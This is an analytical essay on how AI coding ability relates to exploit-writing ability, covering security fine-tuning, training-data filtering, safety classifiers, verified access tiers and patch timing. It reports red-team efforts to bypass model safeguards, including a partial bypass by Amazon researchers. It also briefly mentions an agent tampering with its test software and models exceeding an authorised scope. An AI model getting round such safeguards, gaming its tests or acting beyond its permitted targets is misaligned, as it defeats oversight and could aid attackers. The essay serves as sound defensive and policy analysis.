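Across these five models, ExploitGym scores correlate at 0.34 with Terminal-Bench, 0.19 with DeepSWE and 0.02 with FrontierCode. With so few models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a strong link is still possible. The models also score similarly on most of the coding tests, which makes any link harder to see. Still, programming scores were a poor guide to which of these models would write the best exploits.

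Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that programming skill causes security skill. A larger model with better training tends to improve at almost everything, so two skills can rise together without either helping the other. Statisticians can adjust for this with a partial correlation, which estimates the link that remains among models of equal general ability:

partial correlation = (r_PS − r_PG × r_SG) / √((1 − r_PG²) × (1 − r_SG²))

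Suppose programming skill and security skill each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability. That alone would give them a correlation of 0.81 with each other. If the measured correlation were 0.85, the partial correlation after controlling for general ability would be only 0.21.

Mythos Preview illustrates the problem. It was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index of security tests, but it also jumped on the company's index of general capability. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months of normal progress in two months, which puts the model at least six months ahead. The two estimates use different baselines, and the seven-month figure has a wide margin of error. Taken at face value, though, they suggest that Mythos Preview's security skill was about what its general ability would predict.

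General ability explains the scores in the table no better than programming skill does. Astra has the highest ExploitGym score by a wide margin, but three of the other four models score higher than Astra on the general index. Something more specific than overall ability must explain the differences, unless they come from how OpenAI tested the models.

### What does security training add?

Security skill doesn't seem to come entirely from programming and general reasoning. If it did, extra training on security tasks would add little, but experiments with small models suggest that it adds a useful amount.

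Zhuo and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models on capture-the-flag challenges in two ways. *Cyber-Zero* started with public write-ups of how people solved challenges. One language model acted as the solver and another simulated the command line, which produced realistic attempts without a working copy of the challenge. Training on these attempts raised scores by up to 13.1 percentage points. *CTF-Dojo* built working copies of 658 challenges and trained models on only 486 successful attempts. Scores rose by up to 11.6 percentage points, and the best model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of the test challenges with one attempt at each.

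A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model much about how computers work. They probably taught it to apply knowledge it already had, and perhaps to use the tools properly and submit answers in the right form. The result is good evidence that security training helps, but it also suggests that much of the underlying skill came from earlier training.

OpenAI has done something similar with much stronger models, releasing several security versions of its general models that can be compared with the originals. A security version may do better because it has more skill or because it refuses fewer requests, so the comparison needs care.

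OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol to improve certain security skills and reduce refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of sensitive requests, such as getting around a login or building a chain of exploits, while Sol completed 1.5%. Removing the external safeguards around Sol raised its rate to 2.0%, so almost all of Sol's refusals came from the model itself.

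The difference in skill was much smaller, and Sol did better on some tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were shorter. Sol did better on ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on some of the tasks it was directly trained for.

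ExploitGym scores are available for three such pairs:

| General model | General model's score | Security version's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 points |

The GPT-5.5 scores, from Neowin, come from before OpenAI made the test stricter, so only the differences within each row are meaningful. Even those may not be pure differences in skill. If a refusal counts as a failure, then:

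score = (1 − share of tasks refused) × success rate on the rest

GPT-5.5 scored about 26%, which is what it would have scored if it were as skilled as its security version but refused 34% of the tasks. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol without the safeguards it uses in its public products, but that doesn't remove any tendency to refuse that the models learned in training.

In the GPT-6 generation, the general improvement was larger than the specialised one. The ExploitGym score rose by 12.1 points from Sol to Astra, and by half as much from Astra to GPT-6 Cyber. Bot Mutiny reports the most dramatic figure for GPT-6 Cyber, 948 Linux exploits against Sol's 166, but this comparison is a poor measure of what security training does because the two models are from different generations.

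An outside test found an even smaller difference between the GPT-6 models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, some of the special training taught the model to stay within the limits that a researcher sets, as well as to find exploitable flaws. In a test that surrounded the real target with easy but forbidden ones, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

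These results suggest that most of the security skill was already in the general model. They don't show that it came from programming skill, because OpenAI may have also included security tasks in Astra's general training.

### A security record broken by ordinary engineering

Programming alone can sometimes produce a security result. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can break the encryption. Researchers use a set of challenge numbers to track how large a number people can factor, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

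The record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice in September 2026. *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on September 3. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude and published its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026). Both used coding agents. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and that the work ran on idle machines.

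The method, called the general number field sieve, is decades old. The work it needs to factor a number N grows roughly as follows:

work ≈ e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, RSA-896 takes about seven times as much work as the 829-bit record. Better software and faster hardware can make up for that much extra work without new mathematics, and *Is RSA broken?* attributes the new records to faster engineering. A 1024-bit key, a size found in some older systems, would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. Ivezic reports Weis's view that many organisations with data-centre graphics processors could now break one. The 2048-bit keys in common use would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, far too much for this method to be practical.

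This is a clear but narrow case of programming skill turning into attack skill. Researchers already knew how to attack RSA and needed a faster program. Moving a program to graphics processors is ordinary engineering, much like the work on the financial program in METR's tests. Nobody had to discover a flaw or get past a defence. Lu and Weis also chose the target, and without a similar attempt by people working without agents, it is hard to say how much of the speedup came from the agents.

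### Strong programmers that attack poorly

Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all three coding tests in OpenAI's table, but Sol did better on both security tests. The gap was especially large on SRE-Bench, where Sol scored 55.9% and Opus 5 scored 12.5%. If programming skill carried over fully to security, Opus 5 should have scored higher on the security tests too.

Refusals may explain part of this. Anthropic and Google both offer the most security-capable configurations of their recent models only through separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI tested the standard version of Opus 5, the model may have declined some tasks it could have done. OpenAI's models may also have had more practice at the skills these tests measure. SRE-Bench requires a model to work from machine instructions, which most programmers rarely read and which are scarce in ordinary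 code repositories.

A model can be strong at one kind of programming task and weak at another. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, almost the same as Astra, but only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench, where Astra scored 57.9%. Some kinds of programming skill may matter more for security than others.

The differences between Sol and Astra suggest which kinds those are. Astra scored only 1.4 points higher than Sol on DeepSWE, but 20.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 21.2 on OpenAI's test of moving databases to new systems. It was also far better at attacking networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while Sol never did. The testers had disabled the safeguards on all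 three models.

Attacking a network is a long task in which the model has to try things, notice what failed and change its plan. Terminal-Bench and database migration probably require more of this autonomy than repairing a bug does, so autonomy is a plausible explanation for the shared gains. But Astra's score on a very hard mathematics test also rose, from 83.0% to 97.6%, and two models aren't enough to tell whether the gains came from autonomy, reasoning or security training.

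Opus 4.6 shows more clearly that a model can have one skill without the other, because the comparison is within one model. It found 112 real flaws in Firefox but almost never managed to exploit one. A model can understand what is wrong with a program and still lack the skills in the lower part of the repair-and-attack table. Mythos Preview had many more of those skills, but it also found flaws it couldn't exploit.

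### What is already in the training data?

A model can learn a lot about security from training that its developer would not call security training. Public repositories contain many fixes for security flaws, and Microsoft AI's commit data probably includes large numbers of them, some with notes on how an attacker could have used the flaw. The write-ups used in *Cyber-Zero* are also public, so a general model's pretraining data may include them.

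This makes it hard to say what "no security training" means. Anthropic says it did not *explicitly* train Mythos Preview to have these abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* restates this as the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. Anthropic's statement would still be true if the training data included public security exercises, or if the software tasks used in reinforcement learning included fixing security flaws.

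Outsiders can't check whether a model was trained on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the model was trained on a proprietary mix of public internet data, public and private datasets, and model-written data, and then underwent substantial post-training. Any of these could include security tasks. Developers also buy task environments from outside companies, and a task sold as software engineering or system administration may involve skills used in security, such as recovering a password or working out why a program crashes.

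Testing a model on new flaws rules out memorized answers, but it doesn't show that the model learned its security skill from ordinary code, because the new flaws may be of a kind it saw in training.

Other things also change between one model and the next. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity. Better programming could have improved the model's security skill, but a better pretrained model, more reinforcement learning and greater autonomy could also have improved both at once. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and does not say how much each contributed.

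### An experiment that would settle it

A developer could separate these explanations by training four models of the same size and design on the same amount of data, varying only how much code and how much security material the data contains.

| | Security material removed | Security material kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Little code** | Model A | Model B |
| **Normal amount of code** | Model C | Model D |

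The developer would replace any data it left out with ordinary text, and give all four models the same post-training on software tasks, without security exercises. It would then train each model not to refuse the test tasks, and measure repair, flaw-finding and exploit-writing separately.

If S is a model's security score, then S(C) − S(A) is the effect of training on code without security material, and S(D) − S(C) is what security material adds for a model that can already program. If the strong version of Anthropic's claim is right, model C should write exploits almost as well as model D. If C repairs programs as well as D but rarely exploits them, then the skill of writing exploits depends heavily on security material. Comparing S(D) − S(C) with S(B) − S(A) would show whether a model needs to understand code before security material helps much.

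The experiment would be difficult to run well. Small models would fail almost every exploit task, so all four could score zero. Partial credit, like the 16 signs of progress in ExploitBench, would help, but a convincing answer might need models large enough to write real exploits, which would cost millions of dollars each. Removing security material is also difficult. A filter that searches for words such as "exploit" would miss a security fix that only adds a length check, and removing every commit that adds such a check would also remove ordinary programming knowledge.

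Existing studies cover parts of this design. Zhao and colleagues removed standalone programs from the training data of otherwise matched models, which roughly halved their best-known programming score. Security tests on such models would show how much of the security skill disappears along with the programming skill. OpenAI's pairs come close to the comparison between C and D, since each security version starts from the general model. But the general models had probably already learned from security material, and the extra training changed willingness to help as well as skill. The starting models in the work by Zhuo and colleagues had probably learned from security material too.

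In a cheaper experiment, a developer would train three copies of one pretrained model with equal compute: one on ordinary software repairs, one on security tasks and one on an equal mixture. Testing all three on both kinds of task would show how much practice at repairing programs improves exploit-writing. The copies would all keep the security knowledge from pretraining, but the experiment would test whether training only on ordinary software tasks still makes a model much better at attacks.

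## Can a model keep the programming skill without offering the attack skill?

So far, developers can only partly separate programming skill from attack skill. Some evidence suggests that they can hold back a model's skill at writing exploits while its programming improves, but its skill at finding flaws seems to rise with its programming skill. Developers therefore rely mainly on controls that limit which requests the model will answer and who can use it. These controls stop most attack work in tests but also block some legitimate work.

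### Removing material before training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a skill by removing the material that teaches it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with biology, removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document that contained at least two terms from a list of telltale terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. The second was a small classifier that judged whether the flagged documents' content was dangerous. The first stage cleared about 92% of documents, so the classifier had few to process, and the filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed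 every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

The team tested the models with questions about topics such as virology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

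Filtering's main advantage is that it is hard to undo. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to remove safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models still resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But that retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the result doesn't show that the models would resist someone with a large budget.

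Filtering removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage that contained the answer. The researchers point out that a company with private weights could therefore connect the model to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only.

### Why code is harder to filter

A list of words such as "pathogen" can identify much of the dangerous text in biology, but it would be hard to find security fixes this way because they often look like any other small edit.

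Removing everything suspicious from the training data would also do more harm with code than with virology. A general-purpose model can do without most of virology, but a programming model that had never seen a length check would probably write more security flaws and be worse at fixing those in other people's code.

The models' success when given a passage suggests that filtering out facts may not stop an agent from finding flaws in a project. Such an agent can usually read the source code, so it depends less on memorized facts than on reasoning about what the code does. A filter that removes facts would leave much of that reasoning intact.

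Reinforcement learning could also rebuild a missing attack skill. Microsoft AI's agent learned to tamper with the software that ran its tests, though nobody meant to teach it that. Finding a gap in a login page is a different task, but it also involves looking for something the programmer failed to check.

A narrower filter might work better. A developer could remove published exploits, solutions to capture-the-flag challenges and guides to defeating memory protections, which matter more for attack than for repair. The resulting model might repair code well but exploit it poorly. It is uncertain how long that gap would last if someone retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that relearning would be slow, but they tested only biology. Zhuo and colleagues, however, raised their models' security scores with only a few hundred examples, though those models had probably already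 learned from security material.

### Lowering the skill during training

Anthropic tried a more direct approach with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. It said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security capabilities, that is, to lower them relative to its other skills. Anthropic did not explain the method in the announcement. It described the model as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, so the scores are a rough test of whether security skill fell relative to programming skill.

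On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Whether that is an improvement over Opus 4.6 depends on the baseline. Anthropic has given a score of about 74% for Opus 4.6, but *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier report on Mythos Preview, gives 67%. At best, security skill stayed about the same while programming improved.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the next model in the series, compares several models with their safeguards switched off:

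| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 0% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 8.8% | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| ExploitBench, signs of progress out of 16 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 5.02 | 9.55 |

In 250 attempts on Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.7 produced three working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 177. But Opus 4.6 had also almost never succeeded at this kind of task, so Anthropic's efforts may have had no effect on Opus 4.7's low score. Nobody outside the company can tell without a copy of Opus 4.7 trained in the ordinary way.

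Any reduction also lasted only about six weeks, until Opus 4.8 came out and produced 22 working exploits. If Anthropic repeated the effort for that model, the skill still grew.

Claude Opus 5 is better evidence that the two skills can be separated. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model with no specific training for security tasks, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the company left such tasks out on purpose. SecurityWeek reports that the model finds flaws at nearly the same rate as Claude Mythos 5 but is much worse at developing exploits. Similarly, in OpenAI's published comparison, Opus 5 matched or beat Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, on all three coding tests but scored lower on ExploitGym.

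Leaving out security tasks can't fully explain why Opus 5 is weaker at exploitation, because Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills either, and that model became an excellent exploit writer. Opus 5's results suggest that a strong programming model can lag at exploitation, but not that a developer can reliably produce this gap. The separation seems possible for exploitation but not for finding flaws, where Opus 5's ability stayed close to its programming skill.

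Google has tried to build up defensive skills instead of reducing offensive ones. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them when developing Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google says the model surpasses Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws without human help. That skill helps defenders, but it doesn't show that the model is bad at exploiting flaws.

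### Sorting the requests

If a model keeps the attack skill, its developer can still limit who can use it. One way is to train the model to refuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another way is to add classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. For Opus 5, a simple detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious for a second check, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

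A classifier needs a rule for what to block. Anthropic's scheme for Fable 5 sorts requests into four categories. The scheme for Opus 4.8 is similar but simpler.

| Category | Examples | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, self-spreading worms | block | block |
| High-risk dual use | writing exploits, breaking into a network to test it | block | block |
| Ordinary dual use | finding flaws that other models can already find | allow | block a large share |
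| Benign | debugging, repairing a known flaw, analysing malware | allow | allow, apart from errors |

The function that copies a name into a ten-character buffer lacks a length check. Asking a model to add one is benign. Asking it to search a project for similar mistakes is ordinary dual use, asking for an exploit is high-risk dual use, and asking for a worm that uses the exploit to spread is prohibited.

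The high-risk cases are the hardest because a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may send exactly the same request as a criminal. The difference is who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and the words of the request can't establish either. Even some prohibited techniques have defensive uses, but Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders.

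For Fable 5, Anthropic also tries to block searches for flaws only when other widely available models would miss them. As those models improve, more searches should become acceptable. The Hacker News reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had begun to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws, but still expected to redirect penetration testing, exploit-writing and searches of compiled programs to its Opus models.

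### Handing requests to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic argues that this is much better for the user than a refusal. If the classifiers mistakenly flag a request for help with an ordinary bug, the user still gets a competent answer.

The arrangement also limits what an attacker gains from Fable 5. Anthropic found that, with the classifiers running, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tasks. Users still get the stronger model's programming skill, but little of its extra security skill.

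This works only if the classifiers catch the dangerous requests, so Anthropic sets them to block some probably harmless requests too. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wide margin also reduces the damage from a bypass, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary will probably reach only harmless work.

### How often do the safeguards make mistakes?

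The safeguards on the Opus models blocked most exploit work in Anthropic's tests. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0% and Opus 4.7's from 73.1% to 7.1%, and neither model made any progress on the Firefox test. In a third test, where models had to find and exploit unknown flaws, Opus 4.8 reached the second of five severity levels on 18.1% of targets without safeguards and 4.9% with them.

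A classifier that blocks almost all attempts to trigger known flaws also hinders defenders. A maintainer may need to trigger a known flaw, as CyberGym requires, to check that a repair works.

Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for ways past its safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal bypass, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful tasks. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such bypasses, and aims to make developing them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they succeed.

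Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the release, after learning that Amazon researchers had partially bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic then found that all eight of the other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

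Anthropic reports that its classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. This is not an error rate, because it includes requests that the company meant to block, as well as requests about biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities. It also averages over people who never ask about security, so a security team could see far more interruptions.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 sessions are attacks, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 99 attacks and 1,998 harmless sessions, so about 95% of the flagged sessions would be harmless.

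Developers can reduce the false alarms by narrowing what they block. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The classifiers let Opus 5 search source code for flaws but still block exploit-writing, penetration testing and searches of compiled programs. Anthropic could loosen the restrictions partly because Opus 5 is weaker at writing exploits, so reducing a skill in training can complement blocking requests.

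The model's own refusals are a smaller problem, at least across all subjects. Opus 4.8 refused 0.36% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, before any classifier acted. That test covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the rate for security work alone could be higher.

### Who can use the less restricted models?

Classifiers can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal, so developers also check who the user is. Anthropic began by giving Mythos Preview in April to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted to give these defenders a head start.

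In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the group, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). It also replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the security safeguards lifted.

Since October, organisations have been able to apply for one of the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest is also open to individuals, who must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Higher tiers require more evidence. A penetration-testing firm might show an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every tier prohibits activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

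OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for simulated attacks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). GPT-6 Cyber went first to a few Red customers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. Anthropic mainly lifts safeguards from its general models, but OpenAI also gives its Cyber models extra security training, so its approved users get a more skilled model as well as fewer refusals.

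Through its Fairwind Program, Google gives early access to its models to defenders it calls high-priority. The program had more than 650 partners in September, according to The Hacker News. Shao reports that some vetted defenders can also use Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most advanced model, without its security restrictions.

| Developer | Programme or tier | Permitted work | Who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
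| Anthropic | Defense Access | analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic | Red Team Access | authorised break-ins, writing exploits | organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations, up to 25 users each |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | reviewing code, analysing malware, investigating incidents | approved organisations and researchers |
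| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | simulating attacks, building tools for them | approved customers |
| Google | Fairwind | protecting important systems | governments, security companies and selected cloud customers |

### What triggers the limits?

OpenAI ties its safeguards to defined levels of capability. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole attacks against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Either ability would remove a current limit on how many attacks people can carry out.

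To reach the higher "Critical" level, a model must find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could cause harm before any customer uses it.

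In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although the main published tests covered only one browser and one operating system. The company may have been cautious. It still released Astra with safeguards and limited the most sensitive uses to approved customers, so the threshold determines how much protection a model needs rather than whether the public can use it.

Anthropic relies more on case-by-case judgement to set its limits. The formal risk policy it applied to Opus 4.8 covered biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour, while the company assessed security skill separately. It restricted Mythos Preview because it judged that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws could cause serious damage if misused.

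Since the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic has also proposed a scale for rating bypasses from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A bypass that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been severe, but the same bypass would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

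Government testers provide an outside check on these judgements. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The US government also approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations in June, and it now helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier.

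The export controls showed how blunt government action can be without an agreed scale. They barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 users lost access for more than two weeks over a demonstration that a much weaker model could reproduce.

### Is restricted access worth its costs?

The argument for restricting access to a model is that it gives defenders a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's findings, almost all of the flaws were still unpatched, so releasing the model to everyone would have let attackers search for the same flaws while maintainers were still fixing them. The head start lasts only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, for example one with open weights.

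Critics object that this gives AI companies too much power over who gets the best defences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Its first partners included the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors had to wait. Anthropic's choice had a practical justification, because securing widely used software protects everyone who runs it, including those with no access to the model. Open applications have since made the system fairer. But Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it has suggested that an independent body might be better placed to run such large security projects.

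Cost and paperwork are a particular problem for small defenders. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that Mythos widened the divide between haves and have-nots, because users need both approval and a large budget. Anthropic has since eased both requirements. Mythos 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

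These measures help some small defenders more than others. Individuals still can't get permission to write exploits. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration, and reviews for that tier are taking longer than the two-week target. A clinic with no security staff gains little from any of the tiers and has to rely on suppliers to fix its software.

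Companies also profit from the fear of attacks. Axios notes that selective access lets them keep dangerous skills away from criminals while charging approved customers for them. Shao cites a Gartner forecast that spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. This profit motive is a good reason to distrust a company's description of its own model, but outside evidence supports the central warning. The AI Security Institute saw Mythos Preview take over a simulated corporate network, and Epoch AI found a real jump in exploit-writing. Dramatic warnings can also hurt the companies that make them, as happened when the government restricted Anthropic's models.

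Identity checks can reject legitimate users and approve attackers. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier guide to its verification programme, Anthropic said it expected to turn away some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. Wrong approvals are harder to count, because an attacker with a valid account has reason to avoid attention. Even when an approval is correct, the employee can misuse the access or a criminal can steal it.

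Anthropic therefore adds other safeguards to the identity check. It limits the number of users in the higher tiers, requires stronger login security and usually keeps records of what approved users do. Organisations may use the model only for their own security work unless they get separate approval to serve customers. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without the record-keeping, which leaves Anthropic with less evidence for detecting a stolen account or a dishonest employee.

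## Do attackers or defenders gain more?

For now, attackers probably gain more. They can turn a known flaw into an attack within days or hours, while defenders often take weeks to write a fix and install it on every machine. In the long run, defenders have the stronger position because they control the software and can remove its flaws permanently. How soon they benefit depends mainly on how fast people can fix the flaws that models find.

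### The case for each side

A company can search its source code for flaws before it releases a program, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. If the company works with an AI developer, it may also get a better model months before criminals do. And it has the right to change the program. If an overflow occurs because a comparison uses `<=` instead of `<`, a maintainer can correct the comparison and remove the overflow from every copy that receives the update.

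Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ, makes a broader version of this argument. In its annual review, the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Defenders run the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. But the NCSC warns that defenders must invest to get this advantage.

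An attacker, however, needs only one flaw on one machine that nobody has updated. A failed first attempt also does little to set the attacker back, since an agent can try something else.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, sees another reason why AI favours attackers. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and automated tools handle such clear signals well. Defenders often have no clear sign of success, since a quiet month could mean that the defences held or that nobody noticed an intruder. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off staff or stop a business from running. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

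The same difference may affect training. A computer can easily grade a working exploit, but it can't easily grade how well a model protects a company for a year without disrupting its work. Developers may therefore find it easier to train a good attacker than a good all-round defender, although a computer can also check the defensive tasks of finding and repairing flaws.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes three ways defenders can use AI: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating attacks, and responding to them automatically. Models are already good at much of the work of strengthening systems. Chismon considers automatic response too immature to rely on and suggests starting with low-risk work, such as summarizing reports about new threats.

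### The gap between a fix and an update

Suppose a maintainer learns of an overflow on day 0 and releases a fix on day 30. Half the machines running the program have the fix by day 60, and half of the rest get it in each 30-day period after that. The fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the new version with the old one to see where the flaw was.

If an attacker needs x days to build an exploit from the fix, and half of the remaining machines update every H days, the average machine is exposed for this many days:

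exposure = (H / ln 2) × 2^(−x/H)

An exploit that takes three weeks to develop is ready on day 51, when 62% of the machines are still vulnerable. If development takes six hours, almost all of them are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready. The table shows the average exposure in each case and what would happen if machines updated faster.

| Time for half the machines to update | Exploit takes three weeks | Exploit takes six hours |
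|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 27 days | 43 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 10 days |

Building the exploit faster raises the average exposure from 27 days to 43. Defenders can more than make up for this by updating faster. If half the machines updated within a week, the average exposure would be only 10 days, even with the six-hour exploit.

The calculation assumes that attackers learn of the flaw from the fix. If they find it themselves on day 0 and build the exploit in six hours, every machine is also exposed for almost all of the first 30 days, and the average exposure rises to 73 days. Early access to a better model can help defenders avoid those extra days, but it can't protect machines that remain unpatched after the fix is released.

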